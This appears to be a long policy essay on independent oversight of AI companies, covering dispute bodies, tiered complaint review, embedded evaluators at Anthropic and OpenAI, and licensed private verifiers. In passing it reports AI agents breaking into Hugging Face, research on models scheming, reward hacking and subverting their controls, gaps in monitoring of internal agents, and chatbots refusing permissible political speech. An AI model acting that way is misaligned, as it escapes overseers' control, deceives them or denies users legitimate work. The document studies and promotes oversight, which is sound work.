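The Board rules on AI-generated posts, but there is no sign that it has taken up a dispute over what an AI system told its user. It would like a larger role in AI. Its co-chair, Carozza, told Engadget in December 2025 that the Board had held "really preliminary" discussions with unnamed AI companies. He later announced in *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) that the Board would expand its work to help the wider tech industry, with a particular focus on AI and young people. In April 2026, Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that Meta had so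 far declined to let the Board work with other companies. By July, no other company had publicly shown any interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

Meanwhile, the Oversight Board tested ten models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), asking them to write material that criticised governments, such as flyers and poems. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The test did not require any company to accept the Board's authority, but nobody had brought a complaint, and the companies have no duty to respond to the results. The Board is also preparing guidance on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds, which will likewise be advice to the industry.

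Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press, July 2026) that oversight of AI needs published decisions and standards that a company cannot change whenever they become inconvenient. Those standards could be the company's own, if it commits to them in advance, or could come from outside, as human rights law does. AI companies would find the second condition hard to meet at present. They can rewrite their own safety rules, and a panel hearing a complaint about deception by an OpenAI model would have no pass mark to apply.

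### Dispute settlement bodies under EU law

Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to take a dispute over a moderation decision to an outside body, so this review does not depend on a company choosing to offer it. Users can challenge the removal of a post or a refusal to remove one, as they can with the Oversight Board. Unlike the Board, an Article 21 body cannot choose only the cases it finds important.

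The national regulator where the body is based certifies it for up to five years and can withdraw the certificate. The Act calls this certification, although it is closer to accreditation. The body must show that it has the necessary expertise, that it is independent of platforms, including financially, and that its members' pay does not depend on how they rule. It normally has 90 days to decide a dispute, and up to 180 if the dispute is very complex.

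Platforms pay most of the cost. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user has to reimburse it only if the user plainly acted in bad faith. Users pay a nominal fee at most. They also choose which certified body hears the dispute, so a body that wants more work has a reason to please users, whereas the usual worry is that evaluators will favour the companies they depend on.

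The Act does not let these bodies impose a binding settlement. Although the user selects the private body, either side can still go to court. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but rejecting the result does not by itself break that rule.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, started with money from the Oversight Board's trust. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. More than half were eligible, and it received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It reversed 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up.

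The 59% figure leaves out disputes in which the Appeals Centre never saw the post, and it does not show how often platforms carried out the decisions. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) described the benefits "where" platforms had told users about dispute bodies, shared the content and implemented the rulings, which suggests that some had not. Without a compliance rate for each platform, it is hard to know how much a user gains by winning.

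### Tiered review

Even 24,000 disputes are few compared with the millions of posts Meta was removing every day in late 2024. A popular chatbot could draw complaints on a similar scale, and no panel could investigate them all. Evans and colleagues propose defining the correct verdict as the one a full investigation would reach, and using procedures that need fewer resources to predict it.

Software, for example, could be trained on the panel's past rulings to predict how the panel would decide a new complaint. It would settle the complaints it could predict with high confidence and pass the rest to staff, who would pass the hardest to the panel. The panel would periodically decide afresh some of the cases that the software or staff had settled. These rulings would show how well their decisions match the panel's, and would help train the software.

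This design conflicts somewhat with another of the paper's recommendations. Evans and colleagues warn against relying strongly on precedent to judge truth, because an early mistake could become doctrine. Software that learns from old rulings relies on precedent in this way. Fresh verdicts reduce the danger only if the panel is willing to depart from its own past decisions.

Suppose an adjudicator receives 1,000,000 complaints a year about AI systems. Software settles 95% of them (950,000), staff settle 99% of the remaining 50,000 (49,500), and a panel hears the last 500. The adjudicator's reliability then depends almost entirely on whether the 999,500 decisions made by software and staff match what the panel would have decided.

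To find out, the adjudicator picks 400 of those decisions at random and asks the panel to decide them again without seeing the original result. If the panel would disagree with a share p of all the cheaper decisions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 400)

The margin is widest when p is 0.5, where it is 1.96 × 0.025, or 0.049, so it is never more than about 5 percentage points. If the panel disagrees with 40 of the 400 decisions, the estimate is 10% and the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The panel would then have reversed roughly 70,000 to 130,000 of the year's decisions. A sample of 400 would work almost as well for ten million complaints, because the margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the pool.

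Only about 20 of the 400 sampled decisions would be by staff, too few to judge the staff separately, so the adjudicator would need another sample of staff decisions. The sample would probably also miss rare disasters. Even if the panel agreed with all 400 decisions, the adjudicator could rule out only a disagreement rate above about 0.75%, or roughly 7,500 decisions a year. The results can also depend on who sits on the panel. The panel that split over the councillor's video might have reached a different result if one or two members had been different. Giving some cases to two panels would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of members.

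The random sample is needed because people decide for themselves whether to appeal, so the share of decisions the panel overturns on appeal can differ from the share it would overturn among all decisions. The table shows two imaginary adjudicators with very different error rates, where an "error" is any decision that the panel would reverse.

| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by software and staff | 999,500 | 999,500 |
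| Share that are errors | 4% | 20% |
| Number of errors | 39,980 | 199,900 |
| Share of errors that people appeal | 10% | 2% |
| Share of correct decisions that people appeal | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Appeals against errors | 3,998 | 3,998 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 4,798 | 4,798 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 45% | 45% |

The two adjudicators look equally good from the appeals alone, although one makes five times as many errors. A low appeal rate for errors is realistic for AI, since deceived users may not know to complain.

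For the same reason, the Appeals Centre's 59% does not mean that platforms get 59% of their decisions wrong. The Oversight Board's reversals are an even poorer guide to how often platforms are wrong, because the Board picks cases for their importance. Neither body's caseload is a random sample of a platform's decisions, since both depend on cases that users or companies bring to them. At its 2023 pace, the Board would also need almost eight years to review 400 decisions.

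### What an AI adjudicator would need

A panel that reviews a Facebook post can read the post itself, but a chatbot's answer may exist only in a private conversation, and a user's screenshot could be forged or leave out the question. The panel would therefore need the company's own log of the conversation. The log would need to include any documents the system retrieved and any hidden instructions from the business that deployed it. Without those instructions, the panel could not tell whether that business or the model's developer was to blame. The company would have to keep its logs long enough for people to complain, and users would need a say in who reads them.

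The adjudicator would also need to know exactly which system gave the disputed answer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator's finding should apply to a stated version of a system, with its components and conditions of use, and that an update calls for a new review. The paper is about organisations that verify systems, but the same problem arises in ruling on complaints. If the company has replaced the model by the time the panel meets, the panel may be testing a different system.

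Keeping the old version available would let the panel ask it the same question repeatedly. Chatbots vary their answers, and a falsehood that appears once in a hundred attempts indicates a different fault from one that appears sixty times. The panel could also put the question to rival systems, as the negligence test proposed by Evans and colleagues requires. Kalkar and colleagues note that AI companies hold most of the necessary data, logs and model access, and describe adjudication bodies for AI as nascent.

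An AI adjudicator would also need stronger remedies. When Meta deletes a video, nobody else sees it on that page, but removing one wrong chatbot answer doesn't help other people who ask the same question. The useful remedy is a change to the model, its instructions or its filters. The Oversight Board's closest equivalent is a policy recommendation, which Meta can reject.

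## New independent evaluators

Meta's Oversight Board waits for a complaint and then relies largely on information from Meta. Several organisations founded in the past few years examine AI models, and increasingly the companies that build them, before anyone complains. There are now enough of these organisations to judge how new evaluators work in practice.

### Legal powers

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal and hides this from the people supervising it. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception and builds tools for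 analysing what AI agents have done.

None of the three has a legal right to enter a company or examine an unreleased model. They can test anything the public can use, but they need the developer's agreement for any further access.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, has public money and official standing but no statutory power to demand a model, so its tests of unreleased systems depend on agreements with the developers. British MPs have begun to question this arrangement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)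 raised the question of whether the law should require safety testing before release, instead of letting companies decide which models need it.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover models that a company places on the EU market, so it is less clear whether they cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The AI Office also gets technical assistance from METR. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,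 is part of an existing standards agency.

A law can also make a developer hire an evaluator without giving any particular evaluator a right of access. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits its signatories to using qualified external evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

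### From remote tests to a desk in the building

Until recently, an outside evaluator usually tested a model over the internet for a few days before release. A typical example is the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR (2026) summarised in September. METR had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

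Evaluators learn little from tests like these about how a company uses its models internally, and the Hugging Face break-in began during internal testing. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get nearly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

In the first of two early trials, one METR employee found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents during three weeks of testing in March 2026. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

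Company leaders then made larger promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously and called on other frontier developers to do the same. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

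The accord is easier to keep than Altman's pledge, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without giving it nearly as much access as an employee has. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the programme plausibly met the accord but clearly fell short of the pledge.

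### How an embedded assessment works

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven decisions. The first is scope. They want evaluators to cover at least three subjects:

- **Monitoring of internal AI agents.** Evaluators check whether the monitoring software covers the activity that matters and flags harmful behaviour, and whether someone then reviews the flags properly.
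- **Security controls and permissions.** Evaluators examine what the agents may do and whether they can get around the restrictions.
- **Model alignment.** Evaluators test for deception and similar faults throughout a model's life, including during training.

The scopes agreed so far are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning.

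The evaluators then gather information by using the company's systems, talking to its staff and reading its documents. They can check these sources against one another. For example, an engineer might sincerely believe that a monitor covers every agent, while the logs show that it misses some. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and want the developer to explain any refusal. Transluce says openly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can see the unedited reasoning of a few models, including at least one internal-only model, along with selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

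An assessment can last for a fixed or flexible period, or be continuous. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but the evaluators may leave before the company has fixed what they found. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because frontier models change quickly and someone has to check that the fixes work. Anthropic's arrangement is ongoing. At OpenAI, Transluce has six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Six Apollo staff have four months at OpenAI.

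Evaluations can take place at the developer's convenience, on a regular schedule, after a trigger such as a serious incident, or without notice. US nuclear regulations take the last option far, requiring reactor operators to provide office space for government inspectors and to make sure that employees don't announce an inspector's arrival. An evaluator with a desk and a login at an AI company could similarly read its logs without notice.

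A contract then sets the terms, which include the evaluators' access rights, independence, legal protection and handling of secrets. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable, but it could also let a company turn away an evaluator it finds awkward. OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

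Developers have some reason to worry about whether evaluators can protect confidential information. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

The interests of evaluator and developer clash most directly over disclosure. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would see it first and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can also say whether redactions affected its conclusions. However, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders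 have no other way to examine. An unredacted version of the report will go to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee.

The last decision is where to take a serious disagreement with the developer. Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the board committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. Charnock and colleagues would eventually send the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress.

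### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement in October 2026, and OpenAI followed a month later. The table compares the main terms.

| | Anthropic (October 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with other organisations on lesser terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | A separate scope agreed with each organisation |
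| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Control over publication | No veto over METR's reports | Can request delays; no results on internal-only models from Transluce |
| Redactions | Narrow | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic's terms are better for the evaluator than those it offered shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known that it existed. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

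OpenAI has admitted more organisations, but each can examine less. One of them, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Using four groups reduces dependence on any one group's methods or loyalties, but a problem that falls between their scopes may be no group's responsibility. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

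The limits may already have affected what evaluators can conclude. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published by EconoTimes on December 4, reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated "meta-transparency" rights to describe the conditions and limits of its work. Without those rights, readers might have wrongly taken an inconclusive result as reassuring.

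### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the best test so far of what deep access can achieve. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on building better AI, for which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI instead of, say, extra computing power.

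METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. METR staff held about 15 interviews and saw how much computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training. They also saw the benchmark scores of its unreleased models, its own estimate of the speed-up, and its forecast for a future model.

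METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR then repeated the calculation using other reasonable methods and got estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

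METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear measure of success, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

These figures cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because 2 lies well inside the confidence interval. The answer depends on the other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. This assessment had begun before the October announcement of "narrow" redactions, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The company said it removed confidential material that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it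 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Much of the evidence readers could not see had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A short summary might have been enough if all the evidence had supported the same conclusion, but when experts can disagree about the same data, a reader who has only the conclusion cannot tell how much of it comes from the data.

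Access to Anthropic's private risk report let METR check the company's public statements against its private ones. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

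Anthropic accepted much of this. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. How much METR contributed to that decision is unclear, because the company had already warned investors, before METR published, that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. METR had no power to require any action in either case.

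Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, then asked Anthropic for the report without redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title sent that day, argued that Anthropic could keep the report from competitors and still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11. His argument is strong, since Anthropic had already shown the material to METR without making it public.

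### Levels of assurance and rules on independence

An audit that depends on what a company chooses to show deserves less confidence than one that could detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell which kind an audit is.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
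| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's November assessment does not fit neatly into one level. It used far more internal information than an ordinary pre-release test and examined the company's research as a whole, which resembles AAL-2. But it covered only one question and relied heavily on data and interviews that Anthropic supplied. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled METR, though an assessment of this kind could not rule that out.

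Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. METR's estimate, for example, describes the pace of progress in October 2026. If the pace is still rising, the estimate will be out of date by mid-2027.

Greater access is of little use if evaluators are not independent. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between audit and industry jobs in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess.

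The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, in addition to following its own independence policy. Documenting conditions against a shared standard lets readers compare evaluations, for example on who controlled access and what the company could redact. AEF-1 also gives evaluators a reason to refuse poor terms, although it cannot force developers to improve them.

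In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditors normally check clear claims against settled methods, and research on the risk of losing control of AI has neither. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. She also argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements made from evidence they cannot see.

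This objection applies more to some findings than to others. If a METR employee finds a way around a company's monitoring, the company can confirm this by repeating the steps, even if nobody agrees on how to measure the overall risk. An estimate that research is moving twice as fast depends on many choices that can't be tested as directly, so hiding the evidence weakens it more. Charnock and colleagues' focus on monitoring and permissions therefore looks like a sensible place to start.

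### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four weeks before Anthropic published its terms, answers no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that those supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while METR's staff are close to the people they would be checking, are far too few, and can stay only as long as Anthropic wants them.

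METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no cash from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models, and Gyges also counts this against METR's independence.

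METR's published work is the best reply to this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. The company had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. METR's November finding about the August risk report was also unwelcome to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

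Still, readers cannot tell from published criticism which questions the reviewers were too friendly to ask. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, and would give outsiders better evidence than either side's assurances.

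The complaint that evaluators have too few staff is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. The new money should allow METR to hire more, and small teams have produced useful results. In three weeks, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. But a small team can find a fault much more easily than it can show that there are no others. The FAA's overseers at Boeing, who were badly outnumbered, missed the danger in MCAS.

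Gyges considers revocable access the least serious of these objections, but the improved terms address it least. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can still end the arrangement. METR has some leverage, because expelling a well-known evaluator would be embarrassing, particularly if the evaluator could say why. That leverage is weakest when a finding would hurt the company more than the embarrassment would. Evaluators also know that they could lose access over a hostile report, which may make them cautious even if nobody at Anthropic pressures them. The EU AI Office does not have this problem, because a developer that wants to sell its models in Europe cannot revoke its access.

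## Private verifiers licensed by the state

A government can guarantee evaluators access to AI companies without doing the evaluating itself. It can set the results it wants, license private organisations to check whether companies achieve them, and require every company to hire one of these organisations. Hadfield and Clark first proposed this arrangement in 2019 and argue for it in detail in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that the licensed organisations would oversee.

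In one proposed scheme for self-driving cars, the government sets a maximum accident rate, and private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can keep accidents below it. A regulator might demand driving data from the car companies it oversees and use software to look for risky behaviour. Every car company has to hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's customers and can revoke a regulator's licence if its customers' cars crash too often.

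### The argument for regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's first premise is that governments lack the technical ability to regulate AI directly. They contrast AI laws with Canada's rules on soft toys, under which a toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI laws are rarely so specific, calling for systems that are fair or robust and leaving companies to decide what that means. Governments struggle to hire engineers who could write better rules, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have much incentive to invent new testing tools.

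However, some governments can do this work, at least on a small scale. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe a Chinese standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. They add that nobody knows how this affects the quality and cost of the systems. The UK AI Security Institute has also tested GPT-6 Astra.

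Licensing doesn't remove the need for technical skill in government, because officials still have to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark accept this but expect the job to be smaller, since a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That would greatly reduce the work in a market with many companies, such as hiring software, but would make little difference for frontier AI, which has only a few developers.

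Hadfield and Clark also argue that industry has the skill but lacks democratic authority. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute produced safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so it mattered little that voters had no say in the standards. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination by an AI system, and Hadfield and Clark think that a committee of engineers should not settle the question. It is hard to dispute that industry lacks democratic authority. OpenAI, for instance, decided for itself to stop assessing persuasion as a severe risk before release.

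Licensing might not put the public in charge. Hadfield and Clark describe a scheme for testing whether frontier models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would license companies whose tests give "high confidence" that a model could not do this, and a group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence. Such a group answers to the public more than a company's board does, but specialists would still make the most important choice.

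Competition among licensed verifiers could supply both technical skill and democratic authority. If the law requires companies to buy verification, investors have a reason to fund better testing tools. The same verifier could also work in several countries. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness by different methods, and each country licenses the ones it trusts. A company could then satisfy several governments by hiring one regulator, without those governments agreeing on a common law.

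Competition may not improve the tests. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop run by a nonprofit that promotes these schemes, predicts a "race to the top" among verifiers. Hadfield and Clark are more careful. In their model, companies compare regulators on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to guarantee that all of them protect the public well enough. A company choosing on cost and convenience has no reason to prefer a verifier that is stricter than the law requires, so quality depends on how well the government enforces the minimum.

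Hadfield and Clark cite two cases where government oversight was absent or inadequate. Credit rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, with no formal government oversight and no liability for their mistakes. The other case is the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing. Hadfield and Clark also concede that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may be too little work to support competing verifiers. A government may then hesitate to revoke a licence, because few other verifiers could take over.

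### Telling good verifiers from bad ones

The accident rate is a good test of a car regulator because accidents are common. Suppose two regulators each oversee cars that drive 100 million miles a year, and one group has 200 accidents while the other has 300. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so if the cars drive in similar conditions, the government can tell which regulator is doing worse.

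Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for this to work. Suppose two verifiers have each approved ten frontier models. Each model approved by the strict verifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and each model approved by the lax one has a 1 in 100 chance. Over three years, with ten models each, the chance of a clean record is:

Strict verifier: 0.999^30 ≈ 97%

Lax verifier: 0.99^30 ≈ 74%

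CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft of California's law, a verifier's designation would have lasted three years. The lax verifier would probably have a spotless record when it applied for renewal, even though the models it verified were ten times as dangerous.

For catastrophic risks, then, a government has to judge verifiers mainly by their methods. In Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons scheme, experts would do this by repeatedly examining each licensed company's systems and technology. But that brings back much of the technical work that licensing was meant to spare the government.

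Blind tests would help governments judge verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work so that they don't know when they are being tested. A government could, for example, plant a weakness in a model and see which verifiers find it. This would show whether a verifier can find the kinds of fault officials already know how to plant.

### One verification from start to finish

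American lawmakers mostly use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that the state designates to check AI systems. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that evaluate AI, set out how a verification should run. One of their examples is a school tutoring program that an education company built on another firm's frontier model.

A designation body first decides which verifiers are qualified, and for what kind of work. A verifier approved for classroom tutors would need further approval to test hacking skills. For now, the designation body would look at expertise and documented quality controls, because few evaluation methods have been properly validated. A separate administrator then assigns a qualified verifier to the case, so the education company cannot pick a friendly one.

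Before testing, the verifier writes a plan that states the question, the exact version of the AI tutor, the pupils it may affect, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The verifier can change the plan later but must record why, and its report must separate planned tests from exploratory ones. Otherwise, the verifier could quietly replace a question that produced an awkward answer.

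The plan also contains the access request. The education company has the tutor's logs and complaints from schools, but only the model's developer knows how it trained the model and what safeguards it added. The designation body checks that the request is proportionate and that the verifier can keep secrets. A company that objects has to offer an alternative, such as other data that would answer the same question. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration authority makes a final, legally binding decision. The idea of offering alternatives comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets platforms propose them when researchers ask for their data.

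Public auditors have already had trouble when they needed information from two organisations. Michigan's Office of the Auditor General wanted data about an automated system at the state's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to supply it. The agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information with verifiers who are checking another company's product.

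If evidence is still missing, the verifier can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. This is meant to stop a company from passing by withholding information. It works only if schools treat "insufficient evidence" as a reason not to buy the tutor. If they treat it as neutral, a company with something to hide will prefer that result to a failure.

Suppose the tests show that the tutor often marks correct answers wrong when pupils write in a second language. The verifier describes the problem and the evidence that would show it is fixed. The company can fix the tutor or dispute the finding. A panel of verifiers who took no part in the original work hears technical disputes. After a fix, the verifier retests the tutor and checks that the change caused no new faults. Unresolved problems stay on the record.

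What each party then learns depends on its role. The education company and the designation body get the full report, as does a regulator or court if it needs to act. The developer learns how its model performed in the tutor, but neither it nor the education company sees the other's confidential information. Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous results combined from many verifications. The public gets a short statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limits.

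Parents would therefore see little of the evidence, much like readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Unlike in METR's case, a body with power over the verifier would have seen all of it. That body would also review a random sample of each verifier's work, high-stakes cases, and cases that drew credible complaints. A verifier that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would be barred from taking new work and could lose its designation.

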